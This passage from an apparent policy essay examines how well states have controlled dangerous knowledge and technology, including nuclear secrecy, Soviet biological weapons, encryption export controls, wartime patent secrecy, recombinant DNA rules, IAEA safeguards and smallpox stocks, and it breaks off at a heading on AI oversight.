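American leaders expected their secrets to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to catch up. In July 1949 the CIA named mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, and the Soviets tested one the next month. For about four years the United States had been guarding a design that Moscow already had. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had given the Soviets a detailed description of it in June 1945. According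 to History Today's *Catching Fuchs*, the British caught him only because codebreakers deciphered his Soviet handlers' wartime messages in the late 1940s.

The American government could have known more than it did about Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, blames the division of counterintelligence among several agencies and argues that the project's leaders prioritized avoiding domestic political oversight over stopping spies. It was harder to know when the Soviets would have a bomb, because that depended on how much uranium they had found and how well their reactors worked, and foreigners had very little chance of learning either.

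The government later tested whether a country could design a nuclear weapon without spying. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California hired physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons, and asked them to design a nuclear explosive using only published sources. When they wanted an experiment, they described it on paper and laboratory staff told them what the result would have been. After about three person-years of work, they had a design that experienced weapons designers judged would probably have exploded. The laboratory called this the "Nth Country" exercise because it wanted to know how easily the next country could do the same.

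The exercise is good evidence that secrecy no longer protected the basic idea of the bomb by the mid-1960s. (Kay says the essential science was already public in the mid-1950s.) The exercise is much weaker evidence about building a bomb, since the physicists did not have to obtain nuclear material, machine a part or run an experiment that might go wrong.

In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article by Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work in principle. Morland had pieced the design idea together from interviews and open sources. A federal judge blocked publication in March under the Atomic Energy Act. MacKenzie (1996) argues in *Knowing Machines* that the case backfired, because it drew attention to the article and because the government, by objecting to particular inferences, in effect confirmed them. Collecting such information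 became a libertarian cause. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union then found a detailed weapons report on the public shelves of the Los Alamos library, where it was available because it had been declassified by mistake.

The government dropped its case against *The Progressive* in September, after a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the magazine published the article. No court has issued a final ruling on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional when it applies to a private citizen's own work.

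Officials could have known that their own report was on the library shelf, but nobody had checked. Once they sued, they lacked the power to contain the information. They could not stop every newspaper in the country, and like the government in Bostrom's story about Szilard, they could not say what was dangerous without revealing it. Biologists face the same problem. Lewis, Millett and colleagues warn in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that a late attempt to suppress a result draws attention to it and shows bad actors which approaches experts think are particularly dangerous.

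### Skill as a barrier to weapons

Few countries have built a nuclear bomb, although the principles have been public for decades. Many have not wanted one, and the nuclear material is expensive and difficult to produce. In a 1995 article, the Edinburgh researchers Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that skill is also an obstacle, because a design on paper leaves out the tacit knowledge of the people who make it work.

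The first bomb designers badly underestimated the job. The physicist Eugene Wigner told a colleague that once the nuclear material existed, the rest would be easy. According to MacKenzie, an early plan for Los Alamos provided for 18 senior physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff had grown to about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not expected.

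MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who by then had the world's fastest computers and programs of up to a million lines. The designers said these did not replace judgement, and considered a predicted explosive yield within 25% of the real one pretty good. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, Dennis reports that a national laboratory takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer. Even at the height of the Cold War, the United States had only about 50 people with this level of skill.

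The historical comparisons are less conclusive. Mackenzie and Spinardi stress in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, that the Soviets set out to copy the American bomb using Fuchs's description and still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. But the Soviets also had to build an entire nuclear industry in a country wrecked by war, and nobody can say how much of the four years they spent relearning skills. Dennis adds that Livermore's first two bomb tests failed, although its staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written. However, they were testing completely new designs, so they might have failed even with experienced people.

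MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that somebody willing to take short cuts could assemble a crude device reasonably quickly. Their argument is therefore stronger for a reliable arsenal than for a single bomb. The need for specialist skill can also decline over time. When biologists first used the standard method for copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with what Dennis calls "golden hands", but now laboratories buy a machine. In the preface to *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris, 2016), the physicist Robert Rosner makes a similar point about high-precision manufacturing, which was once rare enough to control but is now available to anyone with the money. Skill can also disappear when its holders die without training successors. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that nuclear weapons could be partly "uninvented" in this way, and *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*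 (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as part of disarmament.

A state trying to keep a weapon from spreading mostly benefits when documents leave out some of the knowledge needed to build it. Its secrecy need not be perfect if a thief who has the documents still faces years of trial and error. But the documents may not be the most important thing to guard, because a single experienced designer who moves abroad could take much of the missing knowledge with him.

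### What the delay was worth

Defenders of classification can argue that it causes useful delay even though secrets leak. Dennis argues that a programme without the necessary tacit knowledge will usually fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, which gives other governments a chance to notice it and respond. Keeping documents secret can cause delay in the same way.

The Soviet case gives a rough idea of how long secrecy can delay a rival's bomb. The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. If so, keeping Fuchs's documents from them would have delayed their bomb by that long, which is about the most that perfect secrecy could have done against a rival with good physicists and a dictator's full support. Secrecy might have delayed a poorer country with fewer physicists far longer.

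A delay is valuable only if the state uses it. According to *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, American talks with the Soviet Union on controlling atomic weapons failed soon after the Second World War, and for the next ten years neither side attempted talks that went beyond propaganda.

During the same years, secrecy kept the American government from understanding its own weapons. According to the essay, which draws on the historian David Rosenberg, senior officials outside the Atomic Energy Commission, including President Truman, did not know how many bombs the country had. Truman was shocked to learn how few there were when the Commission's chairman briefed him in April 1947. The essay also describes war planners in the 1950s who worked without clear objectives or coordination and ignored many of the weapons' known effects. The air force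 command that would have carried out a nuclear attack did not share its intelligence, so it could dismiss outside analysts who thought its plans were flawed.

This knowledge could be gathered, since the number of bombs was a single figure and a government agency had it. A need-to-know rule deliberately scatters knowledge among people who are not allowed to combine it, so a state that applies the rule too strictly creates the problem that Hayek thought central planners could not avoid. The essay recommends letting people within a secure community criticise each other's plans freely, and dividing secrets by task instead of by military service or agency.

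### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it then greatly expanded its own programme. From 1974 much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially did civilian research on vaccines and pesticides. By the late 1980s the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

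In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak by early 1980, but outside experts disagreed. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the CIA, thought the meat story was plausible, and Soviet doctors who presented it in the United States in 1988 persuaded many of their listeners. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Meselson then led a team that went to the city and mapped where the victims had been on the day of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

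Other governments took even longer to grasp how large the programme was. They had suspected for years that the Soviets were breaking the convention, but few had imagined the scale that Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, described when he defected to Britain. He defected in October 1989, when Biopreparat was already fifteen years old.

Western governments lacked knowledge here, and they probably could not have learned much more by themselves. Kay points out that work on nuclear material needs large, expensive and visible plants, whereas genetic research is small, cheap and hard to see. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can look alike from a satellite. The governments also lacked power. The convention gave nobody a right to inspect, and a country that suspected a breach could complain only to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.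 With a right to inspect, governments might have gained some of the knowledge they lacked.

Soviet secrecy thus worked as intended for well over a decade. Historians know about it because people defected and the state collapsed. Any programme that another government has kept completely secret is missing from lists of cases, so the known failures exaggerate how often secrecy fails, by an amount nobody can determine.

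Secrecy did a lot of damage inside the Soviet biological weapons programme. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), found that the programme achieved much less than its size and budget would suggest. Managers kept institutes and teams apart, and many researchers did not know what their results were for or who else was working on the same problem. The rules that protected the programme from foreigners also prevented the personal contact through which tacit knowledge passes. Staff at a production plant could receive written instructions for a process and be unable to make it work, because its developers were in another closed institute. The plant then needed specialists to come and demonstrate it.

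Secrecy also interfered with the response to the Sverdlovsk accident. The military did not tell the city's doctors what had escaped, and some at first treated patients for pneumonia. A local pathologist, Faina Abramova, identified anthrax from an autopsy. The KGB later confiscated hospital records, but she and a colleague kept tissue samples, which years later helped establish that the victims had breathed in the spores. Other Soviet officials knew what had killed the victims and chose not to say, so the state's response did not use knowledge it already had.

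Well-intentioned secrecy can also mislead people. In 2013 American researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. Without any official order, they withheld its genetic sequence from publication so that nobody could use it to make the toxin. Lewis and colleagues argue that this may have increased the danger, because few other laboratories could then work on a treatment. It also kept the sequence from the scientists best able to check the findings. When the researchers shared samples of the bacterium, other laboratories contradicted the original findings about how different the toxin was and how well antitoxins worked.

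### Cryptography

Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, was mainly the business of governments for centuries. By the 1970s banks and other companies needed it too, and academics began to publish research on it. The National Academies place cryptography at the opposite extreme from nuclear weapons, because a cryptographer needs no plutonium and can make progress with a pencil and paper.

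Classifying a discovery achieves little when outsiders can make it independently, as British intelligence learned. Between 1970 and 1974, three of its mathematicians worked out how two people who have never met can exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. Their employer classified the idea and made little use of it. In 1976 the Americans Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published essentially the same discovery, which became the basis of secure commerce on the internet. The British government did not reveal its earlier work until 1997. Officials had understood that the idea was interesting, but they could not have known that academics would find it so soon.

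American officials wanted foreigners to use codes that American intelligence could break, so the government treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. In the early 1990s companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours by trying possible values on about 250 workstations.

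In 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but leave a copy of each chip's key with two federal agencies, so that police with legal authority could listen in. The encryption method was classified. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, examined prototype hardware and found that a user could disable the police's access and keep the encryption. Cryptographers have long held that only the key should be secret, because outside critics can find mistakes in a public method. Secrecy had helped to keep the Clipper chip's designers from seeing the flaw. The government adopted the underlying standard but left its use voluntary, and hardly anyone outside the government wanted it.

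In 1996 the National Research Council published a report on cryptography policy that Congress had requested. Officials had often implied that critics would change their minds if they could see the classified facts. The report is unusually useful evidence on this point because thirteen of the committee's sixteen members obtained security clearances and received secret briefings. The committee concluded that the public could debate the policy reasonably well without classified information, and that on balance the country would gain from wider use of encryption. It advised the government to keep export controls but loosen them step by step, starting with products that used 56-bit keys. The government loosened them more slowly, and in January 2000 it let companies export retail encryption products of any strength to most countries after a technical review.

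Ignorance explains little of this. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, and officials could have learned much the same from trade catalogues. Officials also knew that the public disliked the Clipper chip, because almost all of the more than 300 comments they received on the proposed standard were hostile. They went ahead because they valued access for police and intelligence agencies more than the critics did. But they lacked the power to control foreign suppliers or to make people buy a telephone they did not trust.

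The export rules also had an unforeseen effect on security. To comply with them, programmers had built a weak "export" mode into the software that secures websites, and much of it remained after the rules were relaxed in 2000. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick many browsers and websites into using the weak mode. The public website of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking agency, was among those affected. The weak mode had become entrenched in the way Collingridge described for technologies, although here it was a control that proved difficult to remove.

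Supporters of the controls can point to the 1990s, when much foreign traffic used weak encryption or none. Most of what American intelligence learned from that traffic is still secret. Supporters can also point to a successfully kept secret that outsiders learned about only by luck. In 1974 the IBM team designing a new federal encryption standard found a powerful method for attacking codes. The team strengthened the standard against the method and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Although research in this field needs only pencil and paper, academic researchers did not publish the method until 1990, about sixteen years later. One of the IBM designers confirmed the earlier discovery in 1994.

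The government has also gained some control over cryptography research by asking researchers to cooperate. Researchers resisted when it tried to apply export laws to academic papers and require submission to the NSA before publication. According to the National Academies, the government dropped the attempt in return for an informal system in which cryptographers often submit their papers voluntarily, as a mark of good citizenship. This lets the agency follow work that researchers might have hidden under a ban. But cryptography was a small field when the National Academies described the system in 2004. Its leading journal published about 20 papers a year, while the American Society for Microbiology's journals published 6,000.

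### Secret patents in the Second World War

These cases all involve famous secrets, most of which became public. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied thousands of obscure ones. In July 1940 Congress authorised the Patent Office to withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. Inventors had no right of appeal and risked two years in prison if they disclosed the invention. By the end of the war the office had issued about 11,200 orders, on roughly one in 25 applications, for inventions ranging from radar and cryptography to synthetic rubber.

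Patent examiners picked out applications connected with defence, and technical staff from four agencies reviewed them. One reviewer asked whether an invention bore directly on the war and whether the enemy could use it. The process favoured secrecy because a single agency could obtain a secrecy order, but all four had to agree to lift one.

The reviewers seem to have been quite good at recognising important inventions. After the war, the patents they had made secret received more than one and a half times as many citations from later patents as others of the same type and year. This counts against the view that officials cannot tell which facts matter, though an important invention is not necessarily dangerous.

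Gross could not simply compare secret patents with the rest, since the reviewers had chosen the important ones. He used the way the programme ended. On 30 November 1945 the government lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once, keeping fewer than 800, mostly on nuclear energy. An application from 1940 had therefore often been secret for about five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. If secrecy discouraged later inventors from building on an invention, the early applications should have suffered more. (He left out the patents of the atomic bomb project, which the mass release did not cover.)

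He found this effect among firms that had no wartime research contract with the government. Compared with similar patents from the same year, their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited at all than their secret patents from 1940. Patents that officials had reviewed but not made secret showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy was responsible. The pattern was also absent from the secret patents of government contractors, who could get permission to share their secrets with military suppliers. Most of the difference came from citing patents filed three or four years after the original, and then it faded. A generation of follow-on inventions seems to be missing, although inventors had not forgotten the secret ideas permanently.

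Gross also compared firms' patenting before and after the war. Firms that had received secrecy orders on a larger share of their applications in a field were more likely to stop patenting in that field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and firms without government contracts accounted for most of this effect. Patent records cannot show whether these firms stopped inventing or kept inventing without applying for patents. Gross thinks they invented less, because large firms find it easier to switch to trade secrets, yet they changed their behaviour least.

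Secrecy also kept some products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for technical words that first appeared in the titles of wartime chemical patents. About one in ten words from ordinary patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but almost none from secret patents did. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

Yet the orders appear to have kept the inventions out of public view. Gross tracked words that had first appeared in the titles of secret patents through the text of other patents and millions of scanned books. Until 1945 writers used these words no more than other new technical words, and then their use jumped. This is the best statistical evidence that compulsory secrecy can work, but wartime censorship and military classification ended at about the same time as the orders, so the orders may not explain the whole effect. Books and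 patents also record only what the public knew, so they show no trace of leaks to foreign governments, such as the description of the bomb that Fuchs passed to Moscow.

As far as anyone can tell, the officials achieved their aim, so if the programme failed, it was because of its side effects. Officials had some idea of these. At a meeting in August 1945, representatives of several agencies worried that a peacetime version would lead inventors to hide their inventions and would slow technical progress. But nobody in 1943 could have said which later inventions a particular order would prevent, since the people who might have made them did not know what was being kept from them. This is a much better example of Hayek's problem than the Clipper chip or the number of American bombs.

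Congress made the power to issue secrecy orders permanent in 1951, adding a yearly review and a right of appeal, and officials have since used it sparingly. Between 2005 and 2015 they issued 1,171 orders on 5.8 million patent applications, or about one in 5,000. Gross could measure the harm done by the wartime orders only because there were thousands of them and nearly all those still in force ended on the same day. The officials who decide each year whether to renew an order have no comparable evidence of the harm it does.

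## State controls that worked, and what the failures prove

Pathogen policy and state secrecy have failed many times. Anyone who concludes from this that states lack the knowledge to control risky technology is assuming that the failures are typical and that ignorance caused them.

The documented failures may not be typical. A failed control usually leads to an audit, a lawsuit or a victim, whereas nobody writes a report on an accident that did not happen. If governments tried 40 controls and half worked, but scholars wrote up 90% of the failures and only 10% of the successes, readers would find 18 failures and 2 successes and think that state control fails nine times out of ten.

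Defenders of state controls can credit them with preventing harms that were never going to happen, and can mistake undiscovered violations for compliance. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, concedes that nobody can know with much certainty which biological weapons countries would have built without the 1972 convention. Although the Soviet Union broke the ban on a large scale, he thinks it mattered, partly because scientists could not admit to working on such weapons.

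Asking what the state had to know in each case, and whether it knew it, is therefore more useful than counting cases, which will not settle much.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine genes from a bacterium with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack telephoned him to object that such genes might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg later led a panel that asked scientists to postpone the most worrying experiments. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they suspected were more hazardous.

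NIH turned this agreement into guidelines for its grant holders in June 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned the others to laboratories with different levels of protection. Some also had to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. To apply these rules, officials had to know which DNA a scientist wanted to put into which organism, and her application told them. They did not know how dangerous the result would be, and neither did anyone else. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, points out that the forbidden experiments were the very ones that would have supplied the answers. (Donald Fredrickson was the director of NIH who issued the guidelines.)

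Some of the ignorance was avoidable. Most studies used a laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12. At Asilomar, two British scientists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, presented evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass its genes to other gut bacteria. Anderson then asked the panel that had drafted the strictest rules how many of them had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson regrets that the drafters did not consult more experts on infection, who understood how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic.

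Such experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 and largely dismissed the danger. NIH also paid for a direct test, in which Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the genes of a mouse virus into K-12 and fed the bacteria to mice. A federal court let the experiment go ahead in March 1978 despite a lawsuit to stop it, and the mice did not become infected.

The guidelines took much longer to change than the scientists' opinions. Fredrickson says they were "practically frozen" for two and a half years because NIH had not included a procedure for revising them. The revision went through two public hearings and a review by the health department's lawyers, and took effect in January 1979. After that the rules changed quickly. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, NIH relaxed the precautions for K-12 in 1980 and exempted most work with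 it in 1981. About 80% of all studies used that strain. The scientists and laypeople who advised NIH considered making the guidelines voluntary, but in 1982 they voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

The absence of an epidemic is weak evidence that the guidelines worked, since there was probably no epidemic to prevent. Fredrickson thinks a fair judgment of Asilomar should ignore the later safety record, because nobody could have known it in 1975. The guidelines succeeded in a more limited way, in that officials acted before they knew the risk, paid for research into it, and loosened the rules when the results came in.

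Scientists raised the alarm and wrote most of the rules, so an admirer of Polanyi could claim this as a success for them. But by 1976 scientists' adherence to the Asilomar agreement was weakening, according to Fredrickson, and towns were threatening their own bans. NIH could enforce common rules because it paid for most of the research. Private companies mostly followed the guidelines voluntarily, and none of the dozen bills introduced in Congress in 1977 and 1978 to regulate the work became law.

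### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are both hard to make, so the inspectors can work like auditors. If a store began the year with 100 kg of plutonium, received 20 kg and shipped 15 kg, it should hold 105 kg. If inspectors find only 97 kg, then 8 kg is missing, which the agency thinks is enough for one bomb.

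The inspectors can do this without knowing what the country's physicists have read or discovered. The method is less reliable in large plants. In a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error amounts to enough plutonium for ten bombs, so the agency also uses cameras and seals.

Forecasts from before the treaty help with the selection problem, because they record what informed people expected. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) traces Kennedy's warning to a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight countries that might acquire the bomb by 1973. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually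 acquired it, but Australia, Japan, Sweden and West Germany did not. South Africa later dismantled its six weapons.

Safeguards deserve only part of the credit for this. McNamara mostly estimated which countries could build a bomb, not which ones wanted to. He thought Canada could test one within a year or two but rated its motivation "very low". In January 1966, two years before the treaty, American intelligence agencies already expected only India to start a weapons programme in the next several years. In a 1985 review, they concluded that governments had had weaker reasons to build bombs than people once thought, although they also credited international controls. Trager cites some critics who think the treaty helped weapons to spread, because it offers countries civilian nuclear technology in return for a promise not to build weapons.

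The treaty's worst known failure was in Iraq. Before 1991, the agency's inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), the buildings Iraq had declared took up little more than a quarter of the site, and newspapers had speculated for years about secret work. But the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Policy and the IAEA* (2002) says Iraq was "outwardly in full compliance". After the Gulf War, inspectors found nuclear activities at thirty sites, of which Iraq had declared one. Iraqis buried uranium enrichment equipment, dug it up again and moved it around in convoys while inspectors tried to find it. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Iraqis fired warning shots when inspectors photographed one convoy leaving by a back gate.

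A list of successful controls drawn up in 1990 would probably have included Iraq. Inspectors had counted what Iraq showed them, but they had no routine way of searching anywhere else. The agency could in principle demand a special inspection, but it had never used this power to look for a hidden weapons programme, so its weakness was only partly a lack of power.

In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. It is voluntary, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *IAEA Additional Protocol* notes. The EU says the agency has drawn its "broader conclusion" for 75 states, meaning that it found all their nuclear material to be in peaceful use. The agency is still evaluating 63 other states that have accepted the protocol.

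Even with better tools, inspectors can take a long time to expose a hidden programme. In 2025 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s. Inspectors also depend on access they cannot enforce. They stopped work in Iran when Israel attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. In November the IAEA (2025) reported that they had returned to many undamaged sites but had not resumed full inspections.

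Iraq is also some of the best evidence for controlling material rather than ideas. Inspectors destroyed its nuclear equipment in the 1990s, but its scientists still had their knowledge. A history of the programme on the website exportcontrols.info, written while Saddam Hussein was still in power, warned that he might use the scientists to revive it. After the invasion of 2003, American inspectors found that he had not revived it. Inspections were not the only reason, since sanctions and bombing had also weakened Iraq, but the scientists' knowledge had not been enough to produce a bomb.

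### Smallpox

The last person to catch smallpox naturally fell ill in Somalia in 1977. The next year the virus killed a photographer in Birmingham, England, and it almost certainly came from a university laboratory. About 75 laboratories had held the virus in the mid-1970s, and the World Health Organization (WHO) pressed them to destroy their stocks or hand them over. Since 1984 only two laboratories have officially kept it, one in Atlanta and the other in Russia.

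To control smallpox stocks, the WHO had to know who held the virus, but not what research on it might discover. Smallpox infects only people and causes a distinctive rash, so an escape would soon become obvious. But a hidden stock could go unnoticed, and the WHO mostly had to rely on what governments told it.

In July 2014, forgotten vials from the 1950s turned up in cardboard boxes on the NIH campus. Six were labeled as smallpox, and two of these still contained live virus. The United States was one of two countries allowed to keep smallpox, but for thirty years it had unknowingly kept some at an unauthorized site.

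A more serious exception concerns the Soviet Union, which had proposed the campaign to eradicate smallpox and supplied much of the vaccine. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later said that the programme had produced the virus by the tonne. If he was right, the agreement confined only the stocks that governments were willing to declare and had no effect on the most dangerous one.

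Confining the smallpox stocks may also become less useful, because it protects people only as long as the virus is very hard to get any other way. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail, at a cost of about $100,000. The genetic sequence of smallpox has been public since the 1990s.

### The Manhattan Project

A government can also acquire expertise by running the research itself. When the US Army took over the atomic bomb project in 1942, it did not know how to make enough material for a bomb. It hired the people most likely to find out, and built plants for three different methods of enriching uranium as well as reactors to make plutonium. The army could not have learned from any market which method would work, but it had enough money to try several, even if some failed, so it did not need to know in advance.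 The project cost about $2 billion and tested a bomb in July 1945.

General Groves wanted a strict need-to-know rule, but Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, persuaded him to allow open discussion inside the fence. The scientists met regularly to talk about the whole project. In 1944 Emilio Segrè's team found that plutonium from reactors would react too early in the gun-type bomb the laboratory was planning. Within weeks Oppenheimer reorganised Los Alamos around a different design, which used explosives to squeeze the plutonium. Seth Neddermeyer had been working on that design with a small group since 1943.

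The laboratory might have adapted as quickly under stricter secrecy, but the experience of the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, suggests otherwise. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers there were storing material without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction, because the army had not told them what it was for. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain the danger, and the plant changed its storage after that one visit.

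Openness also helped the spy Klaus Fuchs. A state that employs experts can still ignore them. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, told the secretary of war that another capable country could catch up in three or four years. Groves preferred an estimate of twenty years. The army also failed to warn families near the site of the first test about fallout, although its own scientists had predicted some.

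The project is good evidence that a state can quickly acquire scientific knowledge, the kind Hayek thought experts might have. It is much weaker evidence that a state can restrain other people's research, because the army was trying to create the hazard and paid the people who knew most about it.

### What made control possible

Each of these efforts benefited from conditions that reduced what officials had to know, such as a scarce physical input. Harris, in *Concluding Observations*, counts 15 countries with plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and fewer than ten that supply such technology. Governments could therefore monitor the material instead of judging physicists' ideas, and some people hope they could oversee AI in the same way by monitoring computing power.

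Recombinant DNA fits this condition worst, because laboratories all over the world had the E. coli strain K-12 and the necessary enzymes were not hard to get. But scientists could not easily replace NIH's money. Control is also easier when there are few people to watch, and although a great many scientists did this work, the dependence of most of them on a handful of public funders made them easier to oversee. NIH later left much of the routine checking to committees in the scientists' own institutions.

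It also helps if officials can detect violations. Work with nuclear material leaves detectable traces, but Harris notes that work on the other parts of a bomb has no obvious signature. The smallpox agreement fits this pattern worst, since an old vial in a cardboard box gives off no detectable sign.

Finally, officials have to change a rule when the evidence changes, as NIH did with K-12. The Manhattan Project's leaders changed its methods within weeks but never reconsidered its purpose. The United States had started the project because it feared a German bomb. In late 1944 American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was far from having one, but the work went on. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos for this reason.

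Common features are easy to find in a few successes after the fact, but the failures partly test whether those features matter. American export controls failed on encryption, which had no scarce input, had many suppliers and was hard to police. NIH, by contrast, had only three EcoHealth awards to watch and still overlooked a missing progress report. Favourable conditions make control possible, but they don't ensure that officials carry it out.

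The four explanations of a failure (the state could not know, did not look, acted against what it knew or lacked power) fit the cases as follows:

| Case | Knowledge required | Available to the state? | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failures and partial failures** | | | |
| Ferret influenza papers, 2011–12 | Whether the virus would spread between people | No, nobody had it | Could not know |
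| Odds of a laboratory epidemic, 2014–17 | How often accidents infect people | Partly, in records nobody had collected | Could not know; did not look |
| EcoHealth grants | What the experiments had produced | Partly: the late report, but not the Wuhan records | Did not look; lacked power |
| Tuberculosis suspensions, 2025 | How tuberculosis spreads | Yes | Acted against what it knew |
| Pathogen research in private laboratories | That federal rules did not reach it | Yes | Lacked power |
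| Secrecy of the first atomic bomb | Who was passing on the design | Partly | Did not look |
| Hydrogen bomb article, 1979 | What was already public | Yes | Did not look; then lacked power |
| Western monitoring of Soviet biological weapons | What closed institutes were doing | No | Could not know; lacked power |
| Encryption export controls | What foreign companies could supply | Yes | Lacked power |
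| Wartime patent secrecy | Which later inventions it would prevent | No | Could not know |
| Iraq before 1991 | Where the undeclared sites were | Not from routine inspections | Lacked power; did not look |
| **Successes** | | | |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | Which experiments were planned, and later how K-12 behaved | Yes, though experts on infection had little say at first | Worked, but slow to loosen |
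| Safeguards on declared nuclear material | How much material each site held | Yes | Worked |
| Confinement of smallpox stocks | Which laboratories held the virus | Mostly | Worked for declared stocks |
| Manhattan Project | How to build a bomb | Not at first, but its scientists found out | Worked |

The state's inability to know alone explains two of the eleven failures, and it contributes to two more. A failed control is therefore not by itself evidence of the knowledge problem. These proportions are not an estimate of how often ignorance causes failure in general, because the cases are not a random sample and several could reasonably be classified differently.

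### The claim that survives

The critics' claim is true in a narrower form. States tend to fail when a control depends on predicting what research will find, or on knowing what people would have done without it. Counting plutonium requires neither kind of knowledge, but the officials who judged the ferret experiments had to predict findings, and those who kept patents secret had to know what people would have done if the patents had been public. Better staff or more inspectors would not have given them that knowledge.

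A critic can object, with some reason, that the state avoids the knowledge problem only by using crude rules. The early DNA guidelines held up much harmless research, and nobody knows exactly what it would have found. A state can know enough to prevent a harm without knowing whether preventing it was worth the losses. This uncertainty is a good reason to loosen rules as evidence arrives, but it does not show that the control failed to prevent the harm.

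Another fair objection is that nuclear material is unusually easy to control. Harris ranks nuclear technology as the most governable, followed by biology and then information technology. In the preface to the book that Harris edited, Robert Rosner adds that control depends on being able to identify and punish violators, which may be practically impossible with information technology. Success in controlling plutonium is therefore weak evidence that states can control software.

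Many failures have causes that more knowledge would not remove. Countries that export nuclear reactors have resisted stricter conditions on their sales because they want the business. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their weapons because they would not have signed it otherwise, and Trager thinks arms control generally does not happen when it would limit the powerful. In May 2026 the treaty's members ended their third review conference in a row without an agreed final document. SIPRI blames the weakening of the treaty largely on nuclear-armed states that are expanding or modernising their arsenals instead of disarming as they promised, a problem that better accounting by inspectors would not solve.

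The ignorance that critics blame for failed controls can also result from political choices. In the 1990s governments began to negotiate inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. American biotechnology and drug companies opposed visits to their sites, and in 2001 the United States rejected the draft agreement. Inspectors might have missed a great deal, but governments know less about each other's biological research than they could, partly because they chose not to allow inspections.

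## What AI oversight rules require governments to know

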